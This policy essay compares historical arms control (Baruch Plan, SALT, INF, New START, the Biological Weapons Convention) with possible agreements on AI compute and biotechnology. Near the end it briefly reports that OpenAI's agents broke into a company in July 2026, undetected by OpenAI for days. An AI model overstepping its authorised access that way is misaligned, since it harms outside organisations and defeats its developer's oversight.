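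Chemical weapons have the same ratings as biotechnology since 1953. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology has narrow military use and widespread civilian use. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has intrusive inspections, and the BWC has none. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was older, had fewer secrets left to steal, and already dealt with government inspectors at home. The convention also lets a site's owner lock up data and cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology companies had more to protect and fought inspections harder. The explanation is plausible, but it means the two scales alone don't predict whether a treaty will include inspections. Much depends on whether an industry's secrets are still valuable and whether somebody can persuade it to cooperate.

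### Where AI compute belongs

Vaynman and Volpe left computer chips out of their main data because a chip is a component, not a weapon. Their appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and their military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart, the least favourable combination for arms control. They warn against reading much into this, since states had never seriously tried to limit such technologies and had little reason to. But they are very pessimistic about controlling military AI, and suggest that limits on how states use it might work better than limits on what they possess. The drawback is that other states can detect a violation of limits on use only after the harm is done.

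*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applied the same scales to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Such a model is widely used almost by definition, and it is easy to convert from civilian to military work. Of a model's inputs, Hickey thought compute offered the best chance of telling the two uses apart, though doing so would still be difficult.

Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy it is to monitor. A large training cluster uses a lot of power, needs cooling, and depends on a few suppliers, so it is easier to find than a fermenter. Dodge and Hochberg object that the same machines may serve both civilian and military users.

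As a test case, Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. An inspector checking a run might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

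How hard it is to separate military from civilian computing depends on the rule. If an agreement bans military training runs, inspectors have to tell the two apart, which is close to hopeless. If it covers every run above a certain size, they only have to measure the run's size, whatever its purpose. This removes much of the difficulty of telling military from civilian use, but inspectors still have to be inside the data center.

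Inspections would also expose the United States and China unequally. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because in an open state newspapers and company reports already publish much of what an inspector would learn. American access to Chinese data centres would probably reveal more new information than Chinese access to American ones. But American laboratories also have trade secrets, and because the United States is in the lead, it has more of them worth stealing.

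### Why better sensors can help or hurt

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that whether better monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on how the technology works.

Sensors that work from outside a country usually help. If a state can already photograph its rival's bases, the rival gives up no further secrets by signing a treaty that those photographs will be used to check. Small commercial satellites are the clearest example, and they also let a state publicly accuse a rival of cheating without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

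When monitoring takes place inside a country, that country needs to know exactly what the monitoring state is collecting. The article calls this "demonstrable control". A fixed camera with an agreed resolution provides much of this control. A human inspector provides less, because the host can choose the route and confiscate notes but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A drone provides even less, because it can change course and its owner could prove what it recorded only by revealing how it works. Even under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed flights along agreed routes with agreed equipment, the United States complained that Russia was studying American infrastructure. The United States left the treaty in 2020.

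Technology can also help the inspected state hide things. This makes agreement easier if the technology hides only legitimate secrets, but harder if it hides violations, and most methods hide both.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* rates AI as likely to make agreements harder overall. AI speeds up the search through satellite images, but the inspected state can't tell what a rival's AI might deduce from seemingly harmless data, and the rival won't reveal how its system works. The rating also reflected the strange mistakes AI systems made at the time. Those mistakes are less of an objection now that newer systems are more reliable, but that reliability adds to the worry about what the systems can deduce.

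Daley warns that a series of brief reports that a data centre is within its limits could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with data on electricity use, hiring and shipments of parts. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again with the systems available five years later. Assuming the worst, the inspected state would hand over less information. That would leave more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country would use to demand more access.

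In the numerical example, an agreement needed a 50 percent chance of detection when the gain from cheating was 12, and access was safe up to 60 percent. If better analysis doubles the value of the secrets that each visit reveals, access is safe only up to 30 percent, and the agreement fails. If the same analysis also lets inspectors reach a 50 percent chance of detection with half the access, the agreement still works. A new tool therefore helps if it improves the detection of cheating more than it improves the theft of secrets.

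### Revealing one fact and nothing else

The most direct way around the trade-off is to design a check that reveals only a single fact. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did roughly this. Researchers have tried the same for nuclear warheads, whose design is among a state's best-kept secrets. In one approach, an instrument measures a warhead's radiation behind an "information barrier" and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. But both sides have to trust the instrument. The host fears that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green.

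A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, is meant to remove the need for that trust. In a version that physicists at Princeton proposed in 2014, an inspector checks whether a warhead matches one known to be genuine. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead onto the detectors, the two patterns cancel out and leave a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake would leave a visible pattern. The host can't prepare special detectors to disguise a fake, because the inspector chooses at random which detectors go with which warhead.

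Daley wants any system for monitoring AI compute to have a similar property, "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

An outside body could also inspect both states and report only whether each had complied. Both would have to believe that the body was impartial and that the other state had not infiltrated it. The inspections in Iraq made this harder to believe.

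None of these designs helps if the fact a state must reveal is the one it needs to keep secret. To prove that none of its bases holds a forbidden weapon, a state may have to say where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets. A narrow check also misses violations outside the places it covers. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles if monitoring covered only a single factory, but they accepted this because a few hidden missiles would have changed little between two states with thousands of other nuclear weapons. One hidden data centre could matter far more if it were enough to train a decisive AI system.

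## Nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow

American and Soviet leaders negotiated over nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War while preparing to use them on each other. Their first plan was the most ambitious, and it failed completely.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. It could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and get rid of its stockpile, which then held about nine.

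Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the bomb, and the United States would destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. Controls would come later, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

The order of steps in each plan would have put one side at risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic bombs, with only a promise that the monopoly would end. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

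Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by trading small concessions, so that neither has much to lose at any point. That was difficult in 1946, because the United States had nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so a single hidden bomb would matter a great deal. Some concessions also could not be taken back, since the Americans would still know how to build a bomb after destroying their stock, and the inspectors would still know where Soviet factories were.

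A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to stop it. At the end of 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Preventing accidents

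During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. Both governments wanted a faster way to communicate, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side would have the other's exact words and time to translate them. Operators sent test messages every hour, and the agreement needed no other checking because neither side could gain by letting the line fail.

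The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, because Soviet crews were watching the American fleet and might have thought it was joining the war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet captains had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers twice collided with an American one in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each captain could see whether the other was obeying. The two navies also met every year to go through complaints, away from the press. The agreement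 left out submerged submarines, which both sides wanted to keep secret. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without a serious accident.

### The Partial Test Ban, 1963

By the early 1960s both governments had their own reasons to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air. Fallout was landing on their citizens, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Both also wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

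Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on all tests would need, as Daley describes. In August 1963 they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the other's territory. In 1949, an American aircraft flying over the Pacific had picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Each country carried out more than two thirds of its nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. In the United States, this was partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continue at a vigorous pace. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb 14 months later.

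The dispute over inspections was partly about what instruments could do, and governments can change their minds about that. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that such joint experiments led both governments to new conclusions about their measuring tools. In 1990 the two governments brought into force a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which they had signed in 1974 but had not ratified.

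### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more missiles that could get through Soviet defences. He warned that if he did, the Soviet Union would feel forced to do the same, and both countries would face "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". *No Losers*, Perkovich's study of why arms control has become so difficult, credits this letter with starting the negotiations that produced two agreements in 1972.

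The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. A state with missile defences might hope to win a nuclear war by striking first and then shooting down the few missiles its rival had left. That possibility would give the rival a reason to fire early. By giving up most of their defences, the two sides made retaliation more certain and a first strike less tempting.

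The other agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Negotiators chose launchers because each side could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines being built in shipyards, but not to count spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads under a missile's nose cone. Each side also agreed, in effect, to let the other spy on it, by promising not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

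Counting launchers rather than warheads left a large gap. In 1970 the United States began deploying the Minuteman III missile, which carried three warheads. It eventually had 550 of them, which counted as 550 launchers but carried 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed by putting multiple warheads on its own missiles, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that people who disagree about what arms control is for can support the same agreement, partly because they expect its benefits at different times. Someone who wants disarmament may accept a weak treaty as a first step, while someone who wants stability may regard it as permanent.

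President Richard Nixon also had practical reasons to trade away the American missile defence programme. It had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so Congress might have cancelled it anyway. The Soviet Union already had a working system around Moscow.

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American officials accepted this because they were ahead in bombers and multiple warheads, but many senators disliked the unequal limits, and Congress called for equal ones in future treaties. Winning support at home also cost money. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington's complaint in early 1972 that the talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Perkovich argues that when a treaty needs military leaders' endorsement, they usually expect new weapons in return, so an agreement to restrain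 one kind of weapon can help secure funding for others.

### The INF Treaty, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could hit any city in Western Europe. NATO planned to answer with new American missiles, including the Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides have none of these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle had pushed for this proposal partly because a hawkish administration had to look interested in arms control to get money for new weapons from Congress. Six years later, to general surprise, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed.

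By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and lived outside one missile factory on each side, where they used the sensor that Coe and Vaynman describe. The total ban made their work easier because even one remaining missile would be a violation, so they did not have to count how many each side had.

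The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for decades. Its leaders feared that openness would help the American military. According to Egel and Vaynman, they also feared that letting Western audiences see more would make Soviet citizens doubt their own system. Gorbachev's government worried much less about the second risk, and had already agreed in 1986 to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on Soviet territory.

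Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can reach agreement while relations are tense, but it is a weaker example than they suggest. Reagan's proposal made no progress in the tensest years, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, and succeeded only after he and Gorbachev had met several times. The treaty still shows that governments can begin negotiating long before relations improve, and that a proposal made for cynical reasons can become a treaty if the other side accepts it.

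The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### New START, 2010

After the Cold War the two countries made much deeper cuts, beginning with the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the last treaty in the series, New START, in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* calls this "a modest but real reduction" from the previous ceiling of 2,200 warheads. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for American nuclear weapons facilities, which helped win Republican votes in the Senate.

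Both governments wanted to know what weapons the other had, and they exchanged this information in detail under New START. They shared lists of their missiles and bombers twice a year, notified each other when a weapon moved, and could each make 18 inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors visited a base for deployed weapons, picked a missile, and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover each warhead first, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not what they looked like.

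Such checks are good at finding large violations but not small ones. If a state puts extra warheads on one missile in ten and inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88 percent chance within two years. If the state overloads only one missile in a hundred, the chance in the first year is just under 10 percent, but so few extra warheads would hardly matter.

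Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Progressive Hub reported in November 2022 that they had still not resumed. The two countries were then planning talks on restarting them, but the talks never took place. In February 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's main limits but stopped exchanging data. The following month, a senior Russian diplomat said Russia had stopped sharing all information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, according to Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023).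 Russia soon said it would still give notice of launches under an older agreement.

Without inspectors during the suspension, the United States could still use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a major Russian build-up for a time, but not a minor one. American officials thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. But the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes their "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

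### What has followed New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) describes a news report from the morning of February 5, 2026, the treaty's last day, that the two countries had agreed to act in good faith while they discussed an update over the next six months. Later that day Trump announced that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov also doubted the reported arrangement, saying it was hard to imagine any informal extension, PBS reported.

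The two governments have therefore had no binding limit on their long-range nuclear forces since February, for the first time in decades. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does. Days after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a new deal would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that the treaty left out, and address China's growing arsenal. China's ambassador for disarmament replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

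Little had changed by the autumn. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused Washington of being ready to put reserve warheads back on its missiles, though he conceded that it was not yet talking about a direct increase (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way. In September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

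On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration has no timetable and does not mention treaty negotiations. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told reporters there were no grounds for saying that a dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

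China is now the main difficulty. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and consider treaties between only two countries inadequate. But three unequal arsenals are hard to fit into one agreement. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, cites American estimates of about 4,600 Russian warheads and more than 600 Chinese ones, and gives the American stockpile as 3,748 in 2023. Neither of the larger powers will reduce its arsenal to China's level, and counting warheads would require inspections that China has never accepted.

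Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. When Washington and Moscow last exchanged figures, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. He estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if every launcher is loaded. No country would have to dismantle anything, and each could count the others' forces by satellite. A pledge also avoids a legal problem from 2009, when Moscow turned down a similar American idea partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors.

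The proposal has the same weakness as SALT I, because it would limit launchers but not warheads. Lewis accepts this because he wants to give the three governments time to talk before they commit to building more. Some analysts see less urgency. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* predicted that the treaty's expiry would not start an arms race or lead automatically to a massive American build-up.

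### Why the agreements happened

People usually give one of four explanations for these agreements: fear after the Cuban missile crisis, rough equality between the two arsenals, ease of monitoring, or domestic politics. The first three are easy to compare with the historical record.

| Proposal | Recent nuclear scare | Rough parity | Easy to check from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | No | Failed |
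| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes | Agreed |
| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes | Agreed |
| Ban on underground tests, 1963 | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Yes | No | Only partly | Failed |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Partly | Yes | No | Agreed |
| New START, 2010 | No | Yes | Only partly | Agreed |

Fear made leaders want an agreement, but it didn't determine which agreements they reached. In the summer of 1963, the same negotiators, with the same memories of the Cuban missile crisis, banned the tests they could detect from outside the other country and left underground tests legal. This is the best evidence in the table that easy monitoring matters, but it isn't conclusive. Weapons laboratories in both countries also wanted to keep testing underground, and might have blocked a ban on it even if it had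 been easy to monitor.

It is unclear how much parity contributed to the 1972 agreements. Between 1964 and 1972 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles, but satellites also became much better at counting them, so either change could explain why a limit became possible. The two countries clearly did not need parity to agree on the hotline or the test ban, but it has probably mattered more for limits on the number of weapons, which they never agreed on without it.

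After 1987, both governments were willing to accept expensive and intrusive inspections, so cheap monitoring no longer explains the results. Domestic politics matters most in this period. Jane Vaynman's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Enemies in Agreement*, links agreements between adversaries to political upheaval inside one of them, such as a change of leadership. Upheaval makes a rival's future behaviour harder to predict, so governments place more value on an agreement that gives them information about it.

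The INF Treaty fits this explanation well, since Gorbachev was new and American officials disagreed about whether he meant what he said. The explanation is less useful for the other cases because the United States changes presidents so often that almost any agreement or failure will come a few years after a change of leader in Washington. Truman, for example, had been president for little more than a year when Baruch presented his plan.

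Domestic politics can also prevent an agreement that would make both countries safer. Perkovich thinks American polarisation has made it nearly impossible to win broad support in Washington for any deal that Russia or China would accept. He also observes that Russia has tended to cheat on treaties and the United States to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, although Russia was complying with it.

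### Whether the agreements changed anything

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that this may be because states sign only treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper calls an agreement "deep" if it changes behaviour a great deal. Each side has more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so deep agreements need stronger punishments, and a good record with shallow agreements is little evidence that deep ones would last.

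Several of the nuclear agreements set limits that one side already met. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, five years before SALT I required it to. When New START came into force in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads on 521 missiles and bombers. It was already below the treaty's limits on both, so only the United States had to cut its deployed forces. Russia still had to give up some launchers, because a third limit, of 800, also counted those that were not deployed.

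The INF Treaty is much harder to explain in this way. Many of the missiles it abolished were only a few years old, and neither side had shown any intention of scrapping them alone. The ABM Treaty probably changed behaviour too, though nobody can know how many defended sites Congress would have paid for without it. The largest change was in the two stockpiles, which fell from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each, according to Perkovich's figures. But much of that fall followed the end of the Cold War, when both countries would have reduced their forces to some extent even without a treaty.

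The objection also depends on which game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, Downs and his co-authors are right that a deeper agreement creates a greater temptation to cheat. In a stag hunt, an agreement can change what both sides do by assuring each that the other will hold back, and neither then has much reason to break it. Johnson's letter to Kosygin describes roughly this situation. He did not want to build the defences but expected to have to if nothing restrained the Soviet Union.

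The end of New START is now a test of the objection that the treaty only described what the two governments wanted to do anyway. If that is right, their forces should change little without it. So far neither government has announced exceeding the old limits, but ten months is too short to tell, and Russia has made its restraint conditional on American restraint. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for the treaty, warned in the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both stopped respecting the limits.

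### What AI and biotechnology have in common with these cases

The accident agreements are the closest match for AI. A message like the one Johnson sent about the *Liberty* would have been useful in July 2026 if the company that OpenAI's agents broke into had been Chinese. But Johnson knew where his own aircraft were, while OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were responsible. A hotline for AI accidents would therefore depend on companies noticing the accidents and telling their governments. A laboratory leak can raise the same problem, since doctors may see the first cases weeks before anyone knows where the disease came from.

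In frontier AI, as in the nuclear balance of 1972, two countries are also far ahead of the rest. The United States and China could cover most of the leading developers with one agreement, which is more than Washington and Moscow can now do with nuclear weapons. Open weights make this advantage temporary, because other countries can download a comparable model some months later. Biotechnology has never been so concentrated. Dozens of countries have laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, so a limit on only two of them would leave out much of the risk.

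SALT I limited missile launchers, such as silos, which could be counted from outside, and the two sides then competed by putting more warheads on each missile. Something similar could happen with AI. Large data centres are also visible from outside, so the obvious counterpart to a limit on launchers is a limit on computing power. Developers would then try to get more out of each chip. Biology has no good equivalent of a silo, because dangerous work may need only a small laboratory with ordinary equipment.

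Nuclear negotiators also had time because the weapons under discussion changed little during the talks. Five years passed between Johnson's letter and the treaties of 1972, and six between Reagan's proposal and the INF Treaty. OpenAI's models went from never compromising the UK's hardest test network to compromising it in every completed run within a year. An AI agreement that took five years to negotiate would need a way to update its limits without restarting negotiations.

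Governments owned the missiles and could order their armed forces to destroy them, but they had to win over their generals with new weapons. For agreements on AI and biotechnology, they might have to win over private companies, which own most of the AI models and much of the biotechnology. It isn't obvious what a government would offer these companies, though they might value protection from less careful competitors.

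Plans for international control of superintelligence most closely resemble the Baruch Plan. The leading country would want to see the controls working before it gave up its lead, and its rival would want the lead to end before it opened its laboratories to inspectors. Small steps might help, as they might have in 1946. They would be easier to arrange for data centres than for model weights, because inspectors can watch a country shut down a data centre, but a country could copy weights in secret.

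## The biological weapons ban and the attempts to add inspections

In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which banned biological weapons but had no inspectors. Satellites could not count these weapons as they could the missile launchers that the two countries agreed to limit a month later. The United States accepted a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that it was better off without biological weapons.

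### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence, such as making vaccines. He supported a British proposal for an international ban but did not wait for one, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

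The weapons probably worked. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released germs upwind of boats carrying monkeys, and many of the monkeys became infected. But the officials who reviewed the programme in 1969 saw little use for it, because a disease takes days to disable an enemy soldier and the weather makes its effects hard to predict. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them in response to one.

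Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, also argued that germ weapons gave a nuclear power very little it didn't already have, but were cheap enough to let a poor country kill on a nuclear scale. Because American research was showing everyone how to do this, he thought it was in the American interest for the whole field to stay undeveloped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep the option of retaliating with germ weapons.

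Renouncing biological weapons also made political sense for Nixon. Critics were attacking the government for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. He could answer some of this criticism by giving up weapons he didn't expect to use.

In public, Nixon used loftier language. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, quotes his warning that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" and his hope that the American example would encourage peace. But in private, his officials gave reasons that would have justified the decision even if no other country had followed. In terms of the game models, they thought restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

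### What the convention bans and what it leaves out

The BWC had 189 members as of December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as defence against disease. They also promise not to make equipment for using them as weapons, to destroy whatever they have, and not to help anyone else get them.

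The treaty restricts organisms by how they are meant to be used, and has no list of forbidden ones. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not for a weapon. Arms controllers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the BWC's meetings, explains in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that it keeps the ban up to date, because it covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The same rule makes violations hard to prove, because they depend on what somebody intends to do with the material.

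The convention doesn't mention research, so a state can do a good deal of work on a dangerous organism before clearly breaking the rules. It doesn't explicitly ban the use of biological weapons either. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already done that, and in 1996 the convention's members agreed that it covered use as well.

The ban's most serious omission is any way of checking compliance. An early British draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks, but the final text only lets a member complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual forms, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Only about half of the members submit them, and nobody checks them. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*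 (Fluegel, 2025) calls the result "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government helped to write the BWC and then broke it on an enormous scale. In 1973, a year after signing, it created Biopreparat to bring genetic engineering into weapons work. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that made medicines. The army and the agriculture ministry ran other parts of the programme. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, put the programme's total workforce at about 60,000.

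Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was ready to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Alibek's figures depend partly on his memory, and some historians think he exaggerated. But Western visitors to Stepnogorsk later found ten 20,000-litre fermenters, which are hard to explain as part of a defensive programme.

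In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten bad meat. In 1980 American officials said they suspected the laboratory, but they couldn't prove it. Several American scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. The KGB confiscated the hospital's records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples.

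After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on April 2, 1979. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

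In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed the wider Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him at home. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the BWC.

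Pasechnik defected sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and the Soviet government's rivals learned the truth from his defection. In the earlier payoff example, a cheater was deterred only if it could expect detection within about nine periods. If a period is a year, the Soviet government avoided detection for much longer than that.

### What a ban without inspections achieved

The Soviet case shows that a ban without inspections does not restrain a government that badly wants the weapon. The lack of inspections can also hurt a state that keeps its promise. The United States had no way to prove that it had stopped its programme, and Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed it was still running one in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that an FBI deception operation helped to persuade Moscow of this.

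But very few governments followed the Soviet example. Besides the Soviet Union's, the best-documented programmes since 1975 are Iraq's and South Africa's. Iraq had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, and South Africa's programme was small and aimed largely at assassination. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie calls the small number of programmes an "underlying success" and gives the convention much of the credit.

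James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, has a different explanation. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He expects AI to make more sophisticated weapons possible without changing either problem. He overstates his case when he says only a couple of terrorist groups have used such weapons, since the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War. But if he is broadly right, most states would have avoided biological weapons even without a treaty.

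These explanations are difficult to separate because both would produce a world with few biological weapons. The treaty probably did contribute, in two ways that don't depend on inspections. It forced the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, so they couldn't deter anyone. It also gave scientists and officials elsewhere a simple reason to refuse weapons work.

Nixon's calculation also proved fairly sound. The Soviet Union cheated for two decades and gained no visible advantage over a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk suffered most. This is good evidence for unverified bans on weapons that a state can safely do without, but poor evidence for them on anything that would let the cheater win.

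### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can track material by weight. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if a plant loses that much, its operators have to explain where it went. Bacteria can't be tracked this way because they multiply. Twenty doublings turn a gram into about a tonne, so a state could destroy all but a single vial of its stock before inspectors arrived and start again later.

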